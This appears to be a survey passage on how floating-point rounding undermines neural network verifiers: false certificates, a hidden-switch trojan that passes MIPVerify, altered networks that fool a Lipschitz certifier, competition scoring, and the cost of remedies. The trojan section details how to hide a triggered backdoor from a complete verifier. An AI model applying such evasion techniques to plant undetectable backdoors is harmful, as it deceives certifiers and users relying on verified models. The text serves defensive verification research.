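Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for false certificates from MIPVerify, the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They trained one small convolutional network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.1 and 2/255. Their search had three steps:

1. Take a test image that MIPVerify certifies and darken it until the verifier only just certifies it.
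2. Use the verifier to find the permitted image with the lowest margin, which is now almost zero.
3. Change small patches of that image at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel, and keep each change that lowers the margin computed by the real implementation. Stop when the margin is negative.

Step 3 works because changes this small make the computed scores jump irregularly, even when no neuron switches on or off. The jumps come entirely from accumulated rounding errors.

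Jia and Rinard tried 32 MNIST images and 32 CIFAR-10 images on five implementations of convolution in PyTorch, a programming library. They found an adversarial example in 82 of the 320 cases. The success rate depended on the implementation. With the Winograd method, which is faster but less precise, they succeeded on 25 CIFAR-10 images and 7 MNIST images. With matrix multiplication on a graphics processor, they succeeded on 7 CIFAR-10 images and 1 MNIST image. Some attempts failed because the solver ran out of time before it got close enough to the boundary.

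CROWN, the linear-bound method of Zhang and colleagues, has looser bounds and was less prone to false certification. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. When its lower bound on the margin is positive, the true lowest margin is usually well above zero, which leaves room for rounding errors.

This protection disappears if the attacker designs the network. Jia and Rinard built one in which the first class gets its score from a ReLU and the second has a fixed score of 0.0000001. In exact arithmetic, the largest input the ReLU receives from any permitted image is exactly zero, so the ReLU always outputs 0 and the second class always wins. CROWN proved this, but on all five implementations rounding raised the ReLU's output above 0.0000001 for some permitted image. The attacker can hide the suspiciously small scores by multiplying them by ten million in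 a final layer.

### A hidden switch

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited rounding in the verifier instead. Their network has one input x between 0 and 1, and its main neuron computes

C = ReLU(ω·B − ω + 1)

where ω is a huge number and B is the output of an earlier neuron. B equals 1 for every x up to 0.5 and falls below 1 after that. C is therefore 1 for inputs up to 0.5 and 0 for nearly all others, and the predicted class depends on which of the two it is.

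The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the right answer. MIPVerify passes the formula to an optimiser, which rearranges the calculation in ways that are hard to control. If the optimiser adds the 1 to a number of 2⁵⁴ or more, rounding removes the 1 even in 64-bit arithmetic. C then appears to be 0 for every input, so the whole range seems to belong to one class.

Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether any valid input gets a different class from x = 0.75. Every input up to 0.5 gets a different class. They tested 8,500 versions of the network with each of three optimisers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK), and MIPVerify reported no such input every time.

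Anyone who inspects the weights would notice a value of 2⁵⁴, so Zombori and colleagues also spread it over many layers as a product of smaller weights. The typical weight is about 6.5 with 20 layers and about 2.1 with 50. These multi-layer versions fooled the verifier in every test with ω above 2⁵⁴ and in 92–99% of the tests with ω = 2⁵⁴.

An attacker can attach this switch to a useful classifier as a trojan. In the MNIST demonstration, the trigger is a brightness above 0.05 in the top left pixel, which is black in every MNIST image. The switch has no effect until the trigger is present, and then the attacker can make the network do anything. The extended network passes verification just as the original does, so a tester with all the weights and a complete verifier would miss the trojan.

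Zombori and colleagues propose a simple defence: change every weight by a tiny random amount before verification, then use the changed network. The two copies of ω then no longer cancel. If they differ by one part in a billion, about 18 million is left over, and adding 1 to it makes no practical difference. The switch is then either permanently off or visible to the verifier. Ordinary trained networks tolerate such small changes well. But the defence targets only this attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

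### Theoretical and practical soundness

More precise arithmetic in the verifier would stop the hidden switch, but it would not make proofs hold on every machine. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they also contain whatever the deployed machine computes.

Suppose a network's answer depends on 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic gets 1 and proves that the network behaves well. A machine that adds from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gets 0, and the network can be designed to swap the classes when that happens. An attacker who knows where the network will run can therefore build one that behaves well in exact arithmetic and on most machines but misbehaves on the target. Rechecking the proof won't reveal the problem, because the proof is correct for exact arithmetic.

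Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, demonstrated the problem on trained classifiers. He used a certifier by Tobler and co-workers that computes with exact fractions and has itself been proven correct. It relies on a Lipschitz constant L, the most that the margin can change per unit of Euclidean distance, and certifies an input if

margin(x) > L·ε

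Murray took an MNIST network and added one million to every neuron in its last hidden layer, then made the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost entirely cancel. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding erases small differences between the neurons' values. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, a PGD attack found an image within that radius that the running network classified differently. Similar changes to Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers led to at least 204 and 370 false certificates respectively, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued.

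### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. In the 2025 competition, the organisers found that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting any counterexample that came within 0.000001 of violating the property. The number of wrong answers changed as follows:

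| Tool | Wrong, no tolerance | Wrong, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no wrong answers under either rule. For every tool in the table, the number of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as the number of wrong answers rose. The tolerance had turned credited proofs into errors.

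It is unclear how many of these proofs were false, because with a tolerance, an input can count as a counterexample even when the property is true. For example, the two-neuron classifier with c = 2.0000005 has a lowest margin of 0.0000005, so the property is true. With the tolerance, the input (1, 0) still counts as a counterexample, and a tool that correctly proved the property loses points.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 rules now require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted range. The organisers then run the network on that input with fixed software versions. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any contradicting proof is wrong. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets full points, but the tools that claimed a proof lose no points.

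This is fairer to the tools, but it lets two contradictory answers both earn points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed software also rounds, so it makes borderline decisions repeatable but not necessarily correct for every machine.

### Queries with known answers

Two benchmarks in the competition can expose a false proof even when no tool finds a counterexample, because their makers know the answers in advance.

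SoundnessBench contains networks with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD and similar attacks. Every property in the 2025 version was false, so a tool that claimed a proof almost certainly had a bug. But a tool that never claims a proof would pass, so the benchmark does not test whether a verifier can prove true properties.

The second benchmark, SAT ReLU, covers both answers, with 50 random 3-SAT puzzles that have a solution and 50 that don't. Each puzzle is translated into a network, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness proof. A puzzle with 100 variables and 500 clauses needs 700 ReLUs. The networks have no convolutions and only one hidden layer, so they leave much of a verifier's code untested.

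The competition has not yet made full use of this knowledge. Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. both list scoring against the known answers as an idea to explore.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest precaution is to prove the property for a slightly larger budget than needed, such as 0.1 when 0.09999 would do. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because nobody has shown that the rounding errors are smaller than the added distance. Requiring a minimum margin has the same weakness, and an attacker can also scale the scores to exceed any fixed threshold.

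A verifier can instead include rounding in its bounds. For the sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, it would note that the first result must round to 16,777,216 or 16,777,218, so the final answer lies between 0 and 2. That range contains both the exact answer and the machine's. But it applies only to that order of addition. If the order is unknown, the standard limit on the error of a 32-bit sum of n numbers is roughly

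(n − 1)·2⁻²⁴·(sum of their absolute values)

For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 10, the worst-case rounding error is 0.0006. Actual errors are usually far smaller, so a verifier that allows for the worst case fails to issue some certificates that would have been valid. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding, but two of its proofs counted as wrong under the 2025 tolerance.

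Murray's remedy is to add the allowance to the Lipschitz check:

margin(x) > L·ε + allowance for rounding

The allowance for rounding error must cover every input within ε of x, and the method also rules out overflow, where a number becomes too large to store. A larger L cannot replace the allowance, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount between two almost identical inputs, which means the running network has no Lipschitz constant.

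The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor and loses few certificates on most of the models. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, but Murray recovered most of the lost certificates by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the actual deviations. He compared the check with ERAN, the only other public tool he knew of that handles rounding soundly in networks of this size. In 32-bit arithmetic, ERAN lost most of its certificates on most of the models and was over ten times slower. Murray's certifier covers only fully connected ReLU networks, not the convolutional or residual networks that dominate image classification.

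Using exact arithmetic in both the solver and the network is less practical. Jia and Rinard point out that an exact MILP solver would probably be too slow, and that its results would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep-learning library they knew of offered. Fixing the order of every operation can make all machines produce the same results, but *TAO* reports that this reduces performance and takes considerable engineering effort.

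Quantised networks avoid the problem by using only a limited set of values. If every neuron value and every weight is a multiple of 1/16, each exact sum of products is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the machine's error is less than half of that step, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 restores the exact sum, whatever the order of addition, so the verifier and the deployed network compute the same result.

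The restriction can reduce accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues list three traffic-sign networks with mostly binary weights. The only one without real-valued parameters recognises 81.54% of German signs, compared with 96.45% and 95.28% for the other two, but it also works with smaller images.

### Proofs that another program can check

Machine-checkable proofs guard against errors in the verifier itself. When the verifier reports UNSAT, it also outputs a record that a much simpler program can check. For branch and bound on a ReLU network, this record can be the tree of splits and a short calculation for each leaf.

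In the two-neuron example with c = 2.5, one leaf has both neurons on and a margin of 2.5 − 2·x1. A counterexample there needs 2·x1 ≥ 2.5. In the permitted range, x1 ≤ 1, and multiplying this by 2 gives 2·x1 ≤ 2, which is a contradiction. The verifier only has to record the multiplier 2. The checker repeats the calculation with exact fractions, which is easy because it doesn't have to search.

The record grows with the search because each split adds one leaf. Reluplex needed an average of 1,240 splits per network for the third ACAS Xu property, which would leave 1,241 leaves to store and check, and harder queries can have far more.

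This kind of checking would have stopped the hidden switch of Zombori and colleagues, because a false claim about the exact network has no valid proof. It would not have helped with Murray's altered networks, because the claims about them were true in exact arithmetic. To cover those networks, a proof must also describe how the machine rounds.

Murray's theory does so, and he checked it with Rocq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. The certifier he ran is a separate Python program with no such proof. He developed both with the help of Claude Code and ChatGPT. That matters little for the theory because Rocq accepts only valid steps, though a person still has to confirm that the definitions mean what they should. But a mistake in the Python program could still produce a false certificate.

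### Networks that nobody built to deceive

Rounding seems to matter much less for networks trained in the usual way. Murray found false certificates on three unaltered networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people use for these networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141), PGD found no violation for any certified test image. Most of those images passed the check by a wide margin, and the rounding errors were tiny.

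Jia and Rinard also used normally trained networks, but they adjusted each image until its lowest margin was almost zero. Few ordinary test images would have a lowest margin that small. If the lowest margins of certified images were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one in a million would be below 0.000001, too few to visibly affect the certified accuracy on 10,000 images.

The competition results suggest that borderline cases can be more common than that. The tolerance of 0.000001 overturned 12 of NeuralSAT's 1,382 proofs and 18 of CORA's 926. Kaulen and colleagues do not say which queries these were. One possible explanation is that some networks have outputs so small that a millionth matters. Numerical problems can also arise without an attacker. Jia and Rinard mention that MIPVerify has returned "not a number" for networks whose unimportant weights had been removed to save memory.

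For a company that trains and verifies its own classifier, bugs in the verifier are probably a greater danger than rounding. Running a second verifier and a few queries with known answers would help detect these bugs. The company can also run the lowest-margin inputs found during verification on the deployed machine, which takes very little time.

However, when an authority certifies other people's networks, or someone downloads a model and relies on a verifier to rule out a trojan, the supplier chooses the weights and may know both the verifier and the target machine. Zombori and colleagues had such certification procedures in mind. A proof about exact arithmetic is not enough in these cases. The authority should require a proof that covers rounding on the hardware and software that will run the network.
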